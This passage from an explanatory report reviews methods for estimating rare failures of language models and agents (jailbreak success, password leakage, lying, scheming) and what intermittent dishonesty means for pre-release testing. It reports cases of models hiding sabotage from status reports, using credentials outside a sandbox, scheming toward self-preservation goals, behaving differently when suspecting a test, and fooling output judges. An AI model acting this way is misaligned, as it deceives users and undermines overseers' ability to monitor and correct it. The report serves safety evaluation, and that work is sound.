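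The second assumption fails if the test set misses a separate group of bad prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a small navigation game in which about 0.15% of layouts were full of traps. A test set contained 0.15 of these layouts on average, so about 86% of test sets contained none. The larger deployment set contained about three on average and almost always had at least one, which could not be predicted from the line fitted to harmless layouts.

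The same problem occurred in a language model experiment. A small model's system prompt contained a password and an instruction never to reveal it. For one password, the forecast implied that the worst prompt would extract it with a probability of about 35%, but the actual probability was about 93%.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make their failures easier to forecast. Their objective penalizes the squared difference between forecast and actual scores. Without a safeguard, a model can satisfy this objective by getting worse. In the password example, the forecast after training was about 97.8% and the actual value 98.3%, so the forecast was accurate but the model was unsafe. They therefore block any training signal that would raise the risk on a prompt. With this restriction, the squared error of the worst-case forecast in the password game fell about 60-fold, and the model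 leaked passwords far less often. Ordinary safety fine-tuning reduced leaks equally well but improved the forecast less than 20-fold.

The training only helps with bad prompts that resemble those in the training data. Schwarzer and Niekum chose the rare groups themselves, whereas a developer may not know that such a group exists. They also examined several scores on real chatbot conversations and found that the shape of the tail differed greatly between scores and sample sizes. A good straight-line fit for one behavior is therefore weak evidence that a straight line will fit another.

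### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

The unbiased estimators for repeated runs only work up to the number of runs a tester has made. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) get past this limit in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* by modeling how success rates vary between prompts. They study jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries repeatedly to get a harmful answer, but the same calculation applies to an agent that faces a scenario many times.

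The tester doesn't know each request's true success probability per attempt, θ. A request with no successes in 100 attempts may have a θ of zero or of 0.5%, and in the latter case it would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues assume that θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They estimate these from the number of successes for each request. When the number of attempts N is large, the share of requests that succeed at least once is then about

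A(N) = 1 − (1 − A(n)) · (n / N)^α

where A(n) is the share that succeeded within the n attempts already made. Suppose 80% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3. Ten times as many attempts multiply the remaining 20% by 10^(−0.3), or about 0.5, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 90%.

Feng and colleagues checked this on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. The Beta model's predictions from 100 attempts differed from the measured success rate at 1,000 attempts by 1.66 percentage points on average. Predictions that used each request's observed success rate directly were off by an average of 12.04 points, because they assume that a request with no successes so far can never succeed. In one case, the measured rate was 92.6%, the Beta model predicted 89.4%, and the direct method predicted 77.2%.

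The number of attempts also affected which attack looked more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changed letters and capitalization was less successful than a trained attack model on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth.

The Beta model implies that every request eventually succeeds. In the example above, it predicts 98.7% after a million attempts, even if the AI model would never comply with a tenth of the requests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which used other attacks, modified the Beta model to let some requests never succeed, but the fit was still poor. For one AI model, the modified version predicted 55.3% after 100 attempts, while the measured rate was 67.0%. Some requests had succeeded almost every time and others very rarely, and the fitted curve could not reproduce this two-peaked pattern. Feng and colleagues' formula starts from the measured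 value at 100 attempts, so it avoids this kind of error there, but its prediction for 1,000 could still be inaccurate.

Judge errors also accumulate over many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 63% of the requests that a model always refuses will appear to succeed at least once in 100 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which repeating unchanged requests had an apparent success rate of 100% when the scoring only checked for refusal phrases, 50% when a model judged the content, and 42% in an informal human review.

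### Sampling from an altered model

When a behavior is rare across samples of a single prompt, a tester can use a less safe version of the model that fails much more often. Importance sampling corrects for the difference by giving each failure a weight. If P(y) is the probability that the original model writes answer y, and Q(y) is the probability that the altered model does, the estimate from k samples of the altered model is

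p ≈ (1/k) · Σ h(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ) / Q(yᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model tells a certain lie in one sample out of 10,000 and the altered model tells it in 20%. In 100 samples from the altered model, the lie appears about 20 times. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 20 · 0.0005 / 100 = 0.0001, the correct rate. Directly sampling the original model 100 times would find nothing 99% of the time.

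The altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original also tells a second lie in one sample out of 10,000, but the altered model tells it in one out of 100,000. Nearly every test of 100 samples will miss the second lie and give an estimate of half the true rate. About one test in 1,000 will include it, with a weight of 10, and give an estimate of about 10%. The estimates are correct on average, but almost all of them are too low.

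Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the altered model by steering the original, adding a vector to its internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They keep the altered model close to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities and by switching to the original after the first part of the answer. The probabilities of the remaining tokens are then the same for both models and cancel out of the weight. An automatic search chooses the steering strength, the blend and the switching point.

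One study tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, first by directly sampling 10,000 answers to each request. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the answers counted as harmful may be judge errors, which add up over 10,000 samples.

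Estimates from importance sampling with 1,000 samples per request mostly agreed with the direct estimates. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall than direct estimation, and that about 500 were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts on small sets of ordinary questions, and it reduced the number of samples most where the behavior was rarest.

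The comparison can't confirm the lowest estimates, because 10,000 direct samples will usually miss anything much rarer than one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left out of the comparison any request for which direct sampling had found no harmful answer. For one such request, about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimate that Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer is 5 in a trillion. A rewording with the same meaning had an estimated probability of 0.15%, about 300 million times higher. Even if both estimates are accurate, the first is almost no help in predicting what will happen when users phrase the request differently.

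Angell and colleagues combine importance sampling with forecasting across prompts. They rewrote 309 requests 25 times each, estimated the probability that each version would elicit the behavior, and used 30% of the 7,725 versions to predict the risk on the rest. If F(τ) is the share of versions with a probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new versions exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions matched the held-out versions well at several thresholds, but those versions came from the same requests and rewriting model as the versions used to make the predictions.

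### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe model in their 2026 post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, but they don't reweight its answers. They blend the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version from which the tendency to refuse had been removed:

logits(α) = α · original + (1 − α) · less safe

At α = 0 this is the less safe model, and at α = 1 it is the original. Pernice and Aranguri found that once the model complies with a harmful request less than half the time, the logarithm of its compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. A tester can extend that line to estimate the original model's compliance rate without ever seeing it comply. For example, if the rate is 10% at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6, the estimate at α = 1 is 0.01%.

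They tested their method on HarmBench requests that the original model had not complied with in 100 samples. They drew 100,000 samples of each request to see whether the model complied in any of them, then measured how often each method gave a higher estimate to a request that had produced compliance than to one that had not. Their method ranked the requests as well as direct sampling did while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it ranked them better than importance sampling did.

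This shows that the method ranks requests well, but a method whose estimates were all ten times too high would get the same score. The importance sampling in this comparison also drew complete answers from the less safe model, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues use to reduce variance. The results therefore don't show which method estimates rates more accurately. Pernice and Aranguri note that the straight line is only an empirical finding and may not hold elsewhere.

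### Concentrating on failure-prone prompts

Importance sampling can also change the mix of prompts instead of the model. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used it this way in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, on math problems that models almost always solve. "Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%. They turned word problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem.

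The failures clustered around a few values. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. On another, 86% of a Qwen math model's failures came from problems with one cup of water, where the model converted units for no reason.

The method starts by drawing all values equally often. After each round, it raises the probability of values that appeared in failures, and after ten rounds it mixes in some of the original distribution so that no problem becomes impossible to draw. Weights then correct the estimate for these changes, so a failure on a problem that is now ten times as likely to be drawn as at the start counts for one tenth. The method uses only failures to update the probabilities, so a round without any leaves them unchanged.

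Kim and colleagues compared their estimates with reference rates calculated from 16 to 40 stored answers to each problem. The estimates' 99% confidence intervals contained the reference rate about as often as they should. The method needed up to 156 times fewer samples than direct testing, but the saving was usually much smaller, often two- to fivefold.

This method is poorly suited to intermittent failures. Kim and colleagues asked each model the same question several times and counted a failure only if the majority vote was wrong, which filters out occasional mistakes. An agent that lies in 5% of its runs on every task would pass nearly every majority vote and appear honest. The 156-fold saving came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with 16 votes per problem. With four votes, the saving on the same template was only 1.06-fold.

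### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If reaching level 3 requires first reaching levels 1 and 2, then

P(level 3) = P(level 1) · P(level 2 | level 1) · P(level 3 | level 2)

If a failure takes three steps, and each has a 10% chance once the previous steps have happened, the failure has a one in 1,000 chance. A tester can measure each 10% chance with a few hundred samples, but needs a score for how close a run came to the failure.

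Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, built a system called RARETRAP that works this way across prompts. It studies answers that are extremely long or repetitive, so the score is simply the length of the answer or its degree of repetition. The system turns a list of 200 random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens. It then works as follows:

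- It sends 1,000 random prompts to the model and keeps the 100 with the highest scores.
- It makes small changes to the numbers behind these prompts to produce 900 new ones, rejecting any whose score falls below the lowest of the 100.
- It repeats this with higher thresholds until enough answers reach the target.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The three successive thresholds for the top 10% were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the last group reached the target. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1³ · 0.335, or about 0.03%. The estimate took 3,700 prompts. Direct sampling with the same number of prompts would have found only about one such answer on average. The system needs no access to the model's internals, so outside testers can use it.

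Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four setups, running RARETRAP five times in each. Its average estimates fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the direct estimates. The researchers say that much lower estimates remain unvalidated.

The probabilities also apply only to the artificial prompts. A second model determines how random numbers become tokens, and changing that model can change the result greatly. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B gave an overlong answer to 54.5% of prompts built with its own vocabulary, but to only 0.93% of those built with a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues say the figures are meant for comparing models on the same prompts, not for estimating how often the behavior occurs in real use.

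Dishonesty has no obvious equivalent of length. A tester could have a judge rate how misleading each answer is, but prompts that lead to vaguer answers aren't necessarily closer to producing a lie. Splitting would then use its samples on vague answers and might never reach the lies.

### Scoring an estimate of zero

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) addresses even rarer events by applying splitting to a model's internal activations. It estimates the probability that a certain token becomes the model's top choice, at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Unlike text, which can only change by whole tokens, activations can change in tiny steps. The method moves them toward states that produce the token, while a statistical model of typical activations keeps them realistic. If that statistical model is inaccurate, the estimate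 will be too.

They also examine how to compare methods whose estimates may be zero. A common measure for a true rate q and an estimate p is the Itakura–Saito loss:

L = ln(p/q) + q/p − 1

An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, which makes any average that includes it meaningless. Parulekar and Liu's replacement adds a small constant to keep the loss finite, and lets the tester choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. It is still a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an honest estimate.

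Which method did best depended on the relative penalties for underestimates and overestimates. With roughly equal penalties, the paper's splitting method beat the strongest earlier method on one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to estimate too high. A developer deciding whether to release an agent may prefer that bias. However, the models were tiny, and each test involved a single token.

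### Finding typical examples

A developer who knows that a behavior occurs once in 100,000 samples still needs examples to find out what causes it. Prompting a model to misbehave produces examples quickly, but they may look quite different from its spontaneous failures. Representative examples have to follow the model's own distribution, restricted to answers that show the behavior S:

P(y | S) = P(y) / P(S)

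Direct sampling gives exactly this distribution, but finding one example takes 1/P(S) samples on average. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether any method can sample from it with less compute. They drew 50 million answers from a small Qwen model for each of 20 real user prompts and searched them for simple features such as profanity or Chinese characters. From these they made 21 tasks with rates between one in 100,000 and one in ten. Because they had real examples for every task, they could measure how closely each method reproduced them. They used KL divergence in both directions, which penalizes both missing typical examples and producing untypical ones.

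No method was both efficient and close to the true distribution. Prompting and steering improved little after about 100,000 samples and remained far from it. Fine-tuning the model on real examples kept improving and caught up after about a million samples, but it requires the examples that the tester is trying to find. None of the more elaborate training methods clearly did better. Letting the original model take over partway through an answer helped considerably where the match was poor, which supports Angell and colleagues' use of this technique.

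Xun and colleagues left out methods that need a graded score. They argue that most behaviors are all or nothing; for example, an agent either tries to hack a website or does not. If they are right, splitting will be hard to apply to many kinds of misconduct. A score designed for one behavior could still work, but researchers would have to check that it rises before the behavior occurs.

Physicists have long used graded scores to study rare events, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts their techniques to text. It used 8 million generated texts to study properties that should occur about once in 100 trillion. According to Angell and colleagues, the experiments measured the readability of stories from a model trained on simple children's tales. Nobody could confirm a rate that low by direct sampling, so confidence in the estimate has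 to come from the mathematics and from checking the method at rates high enough to sample directly.

### From single answers to agent runs

All of these experiments used single answers, and some used single tokens. An agent run can contain thousands of tokens, as well as tool results that come from outside the model. This length is a particular problem for importance sampling, because a run's weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. If the original and altered models' probabilities differ by 1% at each of 2,000 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of more than 400 million. A few runs with huge weights could then determine the estimate.

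Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, but they did not test it. The formula multiplies the ratios from each turn and uses a model to simulate the user. Switching back to the original model early would keep the weights manageable. That helps if the first few tokens largely determine whether the agent misbehaves, but not if the decision comes after an hour of work. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that their extrapolation could cover entire multi-turn tests, since it needs only a failure rate at each blend, but they did not test this either.

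Splitting may suit agents better, because a tester can restart a run from a saved point. Suppose an agent sometimes claims that a program works after failing to repair it. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Stage | Runs or continuations | Number that reach the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| From the start to a failed repair | 1,000 | 50 |
| From a failed repair to a plan to hide it | 1,000 | 40 |
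| From the plan to a false report | 1,000 | 200 |

The estimated rate of such reports is 0.05 · 0.04 · 0.2 = 0.0004, or one in 2,500. About 2,500 complete runs would therefore contain only one false report on average. The estimate is less precise than the counts suggest, because the 1,000 continuations in the second row start from only 50 different runs. It also leaves out false reports that an agent makes without first writing a plan, which could be more common.

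A forecast depends as much on the scenarios as on the extrapolation method. A forecast based on 100,000 scenarios from one template applies only to that template, and attackers will change their prompts in response to what works. If a model recognizes that it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra often did in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations, an extrapolation would predict its behavior in larger tests, which may differ from its behavior in use.

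## What intermittent dishonesty implies for testing before release

A developer whose agent told no lies in testing still has to decide whether users can rely on it. The argument for expecting lies anyway has three premises:

1. Models deceive in some test runs.
2. Users run a released agent far more often than its developer tested it.
3. The agent deceives about as often in use as it does in testing.

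If all three are true, an agent that passes its test will still deceive some users.

Suppose an agent lies in 0.1% of runs. The chance that a test of 1,000 runs contains no lies is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If the judge catches half of the lies, the chance that the test finds none rises to 61%. If users start 100,000 runs a day after release, about 100 of them will contain a lie.

| Runs with a lie | 1,000 test runs contain no lie | Judge that catches half finds none | Lies per day in 100,000 runs |
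|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | under 0.01% | 0.7% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 61% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 95% | 10 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 99.5% | 1 |

The premises don't quite establish the conclusion. The evidence for the first comes from models that failed a test, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro with its covert sabotage, and an agent that passes might be one that never lies. What follows is that passing leaves room for many lies. By the rule of three, n clean test runs show with 95% confidence that the expected number of lies in N later runs is below about

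3N / n

After 1,000 clean runs, an agent could still tell 300 lies a day. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, assuming no prior knowledge, gives the agent a 1% chance of completing its first 100,000 runs without a lie.

The second premise is hard to dispute. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's main behavioral audit consisted of 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. A behavior that occurs in 0.01% of sessions would have a 79% chance of never appearing in 2,300 independent sessions. The audit covered many kinds of behavior, so probably only some of the sessions gave the model a reason to lie.

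### Lies that pass as clean runs

Lies are harder to detect in testing than actions such as deleting a file without permission, because a tester can notice that a file is missing, but a lie can also deceive the judge. The more convincing the lie, the more likely the judge is to score the run as clean.

Training can make this worse. Suppose an agent tells crude lies in 1% of runs and subtle ones in 0.5%, and the judge catches all the crude lies and none of the subtle ones. If the developer trains the agent until the judge finds nothing, the measured rate falls from 1% to zero, but the true rate falls only from 1.5% to 0.5%, and the judge's sensitivity drops from 67% to zero.

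*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, found that some models responded to harmful requests with answers that looked dangerous but contained subtle errors that made them harmless. These answers fooled every judge in the study that read only the output. The judges counted them as successful attacks, which made the models look less safe than they were. A judge that reads only the output would also miss a false report of finished work, but that mistake would make the model look safer than it is.

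More capable models were better at this kind of deception, and the tendency varied unpredictably even between models of the same family, so a judge that worked on one version of an agent may fail on the next. Linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations, reliably detected the false answers, but outside testers rarely have access to activations.

Testers can also give the judge more to read. In *Simulating and Understanding Deceptive Behaviors in Long-Horizon Interactions*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models carry out 14 connected consulting tasks for a simulated supervisor. An auditor then examined every step together with the whole record, because a claim can look fine until someone compares it with what the agent wrote several tasks earlier. They cite research that found people do only slightly better than chance when they judge the honesty of statements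 one at a time.

Reading a model's written reasoning also helps, but not always. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested five models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the task. In some runs, the agent acted covertly but its reasoning showed no sign of it. The most reliable scenarios for measuring dishonesty let the tester know the truth independently of the model, for example from a log showing that the tests failed.

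### Asking the agent again

A user who doubts a report may ask the agent the same question again. If each answer is a lie with probability q and the answers are independent, the chance that all k answers are lies is qᵏ. If q is 20%, three answers would all be lies 0.8% of the time.

Answers from the same agent are rarely independent. If ρ is the correlation between two answers, the probability that the second is a lie when the first was a lie is

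q + ρ(1 − q)

| Correlation between answers | Second answer is also a lie |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 100% |

When a model lies in a conversation, the lie becomes part of the text it uses to write its next answer. Xu and colleagues designed their tasks around this. In one of their examples, new data contradict an estimate the agent gave earlier, so the agent has a reason to hide the error to stay credible.

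Starting a new conversation removes the earlier lie from the text, but it doesn't help if the scenario provokes the lie. The concentrated agent described earlier would lie in every fresh conversation about a bad scenario. Using a second copy of the same model to check the first has the same weakness. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, but identical answers may all be the same lie.

Asking a more specific question can work better than repeating a general one. In the sabotage run that Lynch and colleagues describe in most detail, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the training job load a file of zeros instead of the approved one, then decided not to mention this in its status report. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved files and whether the summary left out any local changes. The model wrote that these questions had left it "no room to lie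 by omission". Another request for a summary might have produced the same omission. This is one transcript, though, and another agent might answer the specific question falsely. Comparing the loaded file with the approved one would have revealed the swap without relying on the agent's honesty.

### Why a test can overstate or understate the rate

The third premise is the weakest. Testers build scenarios to provoke failures, so the failure rates they find may be much higher than in ordinary use. Ruan and colleagues built their benchmark of 400 scenarios by generating candidates automatically, running four models on them, and keeping only those in which at least one model schemed.

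Suppose, for example, that models scheme in 1% of runs in 90% of scenarios and in 50% of runs in the other 10%, for an average of 5.9%. If four models run each scenario once and the filter keeps scenarios where at least one schemes, it keeps about 4% of the mild scenarios and 94% of the bad ones. Models would then scheme in about 37% of fresh runs on the remaining scenarios. Fresh runs remove the discovery bias from each scenario's measured rate, but the benchmark still consists mostly of unusually bad scenarios.

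The filter also ran with a long-term goal, such as self-preservation, in the agent's instructions and a hint that encouraged the agent to pursue it. Ruan and colleagues later removed these elements to measure their effects and found that the goal had the strongest influence. Adding it sharply raised scheming in all five models. Few users give an agent such a goal, so the rates without it are a better guide to ordinary use, though the models still schemed in a nontrivial share of those runs. Some of the scenarios may also have been unfair, because an agent that can't do its job honestly has more reason to pretend. Human raters checked 40 scenarios and gave an average of 2.70 out of 4 for whether the agent could complete the task.

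But a test can also understate the rate. Xu and colleagues interrupted their agents' work with problems at four levels of pressure. In a mild version, part of a survey dataset was missing; in the most severe, all the primary research was lost. Deception became more common as the pressure rose, and it varied greatly between the 11 models, some of which hardly deceived at all.

A test with too few high-pressure runs would underestimate how often an agent lies. Suppose an agent lies in 0.05% of ordinary runs and 2% of runs under heavy pressure. If 2% of test runs involve heavy pressure, the measured rate is 0.09%. At a company where 20% of runs involve heavy pressure, the rate is 0.44%, about five times as high.

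The company that deploys an agent can also raise the rate of dishonesty through its instructions. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than Anthropic's other recent models. It more often followed system-prompt instructions to make knowingly false statements. A rate measured with neutral system prompts would not apply to customers of a company that gives such instructions.

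### The Mythos 5.2 results

Anthropic tested its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. Pogorelec reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

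These are unauthorized actions and may not involve lies, but the same statistical reasoning applies. The improvement over Mythos 5 is large enough to detect with about 20 independent scenarios per model. But detecting a real difference between 3.1% and 3.3% with 80% power would take about 120,000 per model, so the figures are no reason to prefer Mythos 5.2 to Opus 5.5.

The 3.1% rate also depends on the weakened sandbox. To estimate how often Mythos 5.2 would do this in use, a developer has to multiply that rate by the share of runs that offer a similar opportunity. If one run in 1,000 offers one, the developer should expect about 3 cases per 100,000 runs, provided the model responds to real opportunities as it did in the test.

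### When the model suspects a test

That condition is doubtful for Mythos 5.2. It said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

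Let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test. If it misbehaves at rate r₁ in those runs and r₂ in the others, the measured rate is

a · r₁ + (1 − a) · r₂

In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when suspicious and is never suspicious in real use. If a is 96%, the rate in use would then be 25 times the measured rate. A test of 1,000 runs with no misbehavior would include only 40 in which the model suspected nothing, enough to show that r₂ is below about 7% but no more.

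The worst case is probably too pessimistic. A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or behave the same either way. It may also have the same suspicion during real work, which would make the test less misleading.

Suspicion of being tested can even make behavior worse. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the instructions in the four incidents of unauthorized access mentioned earlier described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In the sabotage scenario of Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about a possible evaluation in 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5 of 20, and each model from other companies in at most 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro also sabotaged most often, but its own runs don't settle whether its suspicion and the sabotage are connected.

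A tester therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that the true rate is higher than the measured rate. Reporting results separately for runs with and without stated suspicion of a test would help somewhat, but a model may suspect it without stating it. Lynch and colleagues chose their main transcripts from runs in which the model did not mention an evaluation, and they acknowledge that this falls far short of ruling out unspoken awareness.

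### Lowering the rate without reaching zero

Training can greatly reduce covert misbehavior. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. They counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. The rate for o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

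A rate of 0.4% is 400 cases in every 100,000 comparable runs. The researchers also found causal evidence that models act covertly less often when they recognize an evaluation, so they couldn't rule out that recognition explained part of the drop. It could explain the whole drop only if the trained model suspected a test in at least 97% of runs, even if it never misbehaved when suspicious. UK AISI's figure of 96% for Mythos 5.2 is close to that, so anyone repeating such an experiment on a current model needs to measure awareness before and after the training.

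Later results are similar. The rate fell from 39% with Mythos 5 to 3.1% with Mythos 5.2, which is still well above zero. Good results on a known scenario also don't show that a fix works elsewhere. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the blackmail scenarios its researchers published in 2025. But when Lynch and colleagues looked for failures in new scenarios, they found several in newer Claude models, including Opus 4.8's mislabeling of transcripts.

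Developers need more than one kind of evidence to judge the remaining risk. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. It concludes that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice and that the expected harm from undiscovered context-dependent misalignment is low. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes and that context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than expected.

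METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would have produced it too.

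Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If limited capability is the main reason for calling a model safe, the developer has to make the case again for every more capable model, even if the measured misbehavior rate stays the same.

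### Choosing a release policy

A developer could start by publishing counts instead of only a percentage or a statement that testers found no lies. For example, it might report no lies in 3,000 runs across 300 scenarios, and add that the judge caught 14 of 20 lies planted by testers. If the runs are independent, the judge's estimated sensitivity of 70% puts the upper limit on the agent's rate of lying at about 0.14%. Readers can also see that the sensitivity estimate is based on only 20 planted lies. The true sensitivity could be as low as 48%, which would raise the limit to 0.21%.

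The rate of misbehavior also depends on the unit being counted. Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a completion is a single response and a typical agent run contains 50, up to 0.5% of runs could include such an action.

A developer should set limits before the test and base them on severity. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic did not make clear what result would have triggered its next biological risk threshold. The same complaint would apply to any dishonesty test without a stated limit. A developer can choose a limit by dividing the number of cases it would tolerate by the expected number of runs. The limits in this table are invented and assume 100,000 runs a day.

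| Type of lie | Tolerable number | Maximum rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstating how carefully it checked its work | 100 a day | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Claiming that failed tests passed | 1 a day | 0.001% | 300,000 |
| Hiding the destruction of customer data | 1 a year | about 0.000003% | about 110 million |

A company could run the first test in a few days, and perhaps the second at great expense, but it can't run the third. To release the agent responsibly, it would have to make the third kind of lie less harmful, for example by keeping backups the agent can't reach.

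After a failure, developers usually change the training or the system prompt and test again. The second test needs scenarios that nobody used while developing the fix. Even a set of unseen scenarios loses its value if the developer uses it to choose between many fixes. Suppose ten fixes all leave the true failure rate at 1%, and each gets a 300-run test. There is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass without a failure, and the developer will probably pick that one. The chosen fix then needs another test on new scenarios.

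Developers can also release an agent in stages. If a test of 1,000 runs finds no lies, the expected number of lies in a first stage of 10,000 runs is below about 30. If that stage also has no lies, the expected number in a second stage of 100,000 runs is again below about 30. An agent that lies in 0.1% of runs would probably not reach the second stage. It would tell about ten lies in the first, and even a judge with only a 50% chance of catching each lie would miss all of them less than 1% of the time.

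The staged access that companies already offer is often meant to limit misuse by users rather than dishonesty by the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. This reduces the risk from dangerous users, but there is no obvious reason for Fable to lie less often than Mythos. A staged release aimed at dishonesty would limit the number of runs or the importance of the tasks.

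Agents also do a lot of work inside AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents used at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Developers could count agents' lies in this work before public release, although their researchers may give agents different tasks than ordinary customers do.

Lies are harder to count once an agent is in use than in a test, because nobody has prepared the correct answers. Ruan and colleagues report an F1 score of 90.73% for their automated monitor, SCOUT. F1 combines the share of true cases a monitor finds with the share of its flags that are correct. If both shares are 91% in a sample where half of the runs contain scheming, the monitor wrongly flags about 9% of the runs without scheming. At the same rates, it would raise about 91 correct flags and 9,000 false ones among 100,000 runs with 100 real cases.

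Careful reading of a random sample avoids this problem. A team that checks 500 runs a day against the files and logs would read 15,000 in a month. If the rate of lying is 0.1%, the team would find about 15 lies, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.06% to 0.16%, and could tell whether the rate was far above the one measured in testing. The team would still miss very rare lies and any that leave no contradicting evidence. Staged release also helps little if the first serious lie does irreversible damage or only comes to light months later.

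### Noise or disposition

Whether developers should extrapolate from a few lies in a test depends partly on what caused them. The lies may be noise, meaning occasional errors with no common aim, or they may come from a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to deceive in certain circumstances.

Several findings support noise as the explanation for intermittent misbehavior. Random sampling and ambiguous instructions can make even a coherent model vary its behavior. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1's rare unwanted actions were attempts to complete the user's task rather than pursue an independent goal. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-running strategic deception, although it might miss the most skillful cases.

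Other findings are hard to explain as random error. Xu and colleagues found that deception rose with pressure, and Ruan and colleagues found that scheming rose when agents had an explicit goal. When Ruan and colleagues monitored the agents' actions but not their reasoning, several closed models schemed more often than without monitoring. In Gemini's sabotage run, the model reasoned that canceling the job would alert the team, so it chose a method they would not notice and then hid the change. A random slip is unlikely to produce such a consistent sequence.

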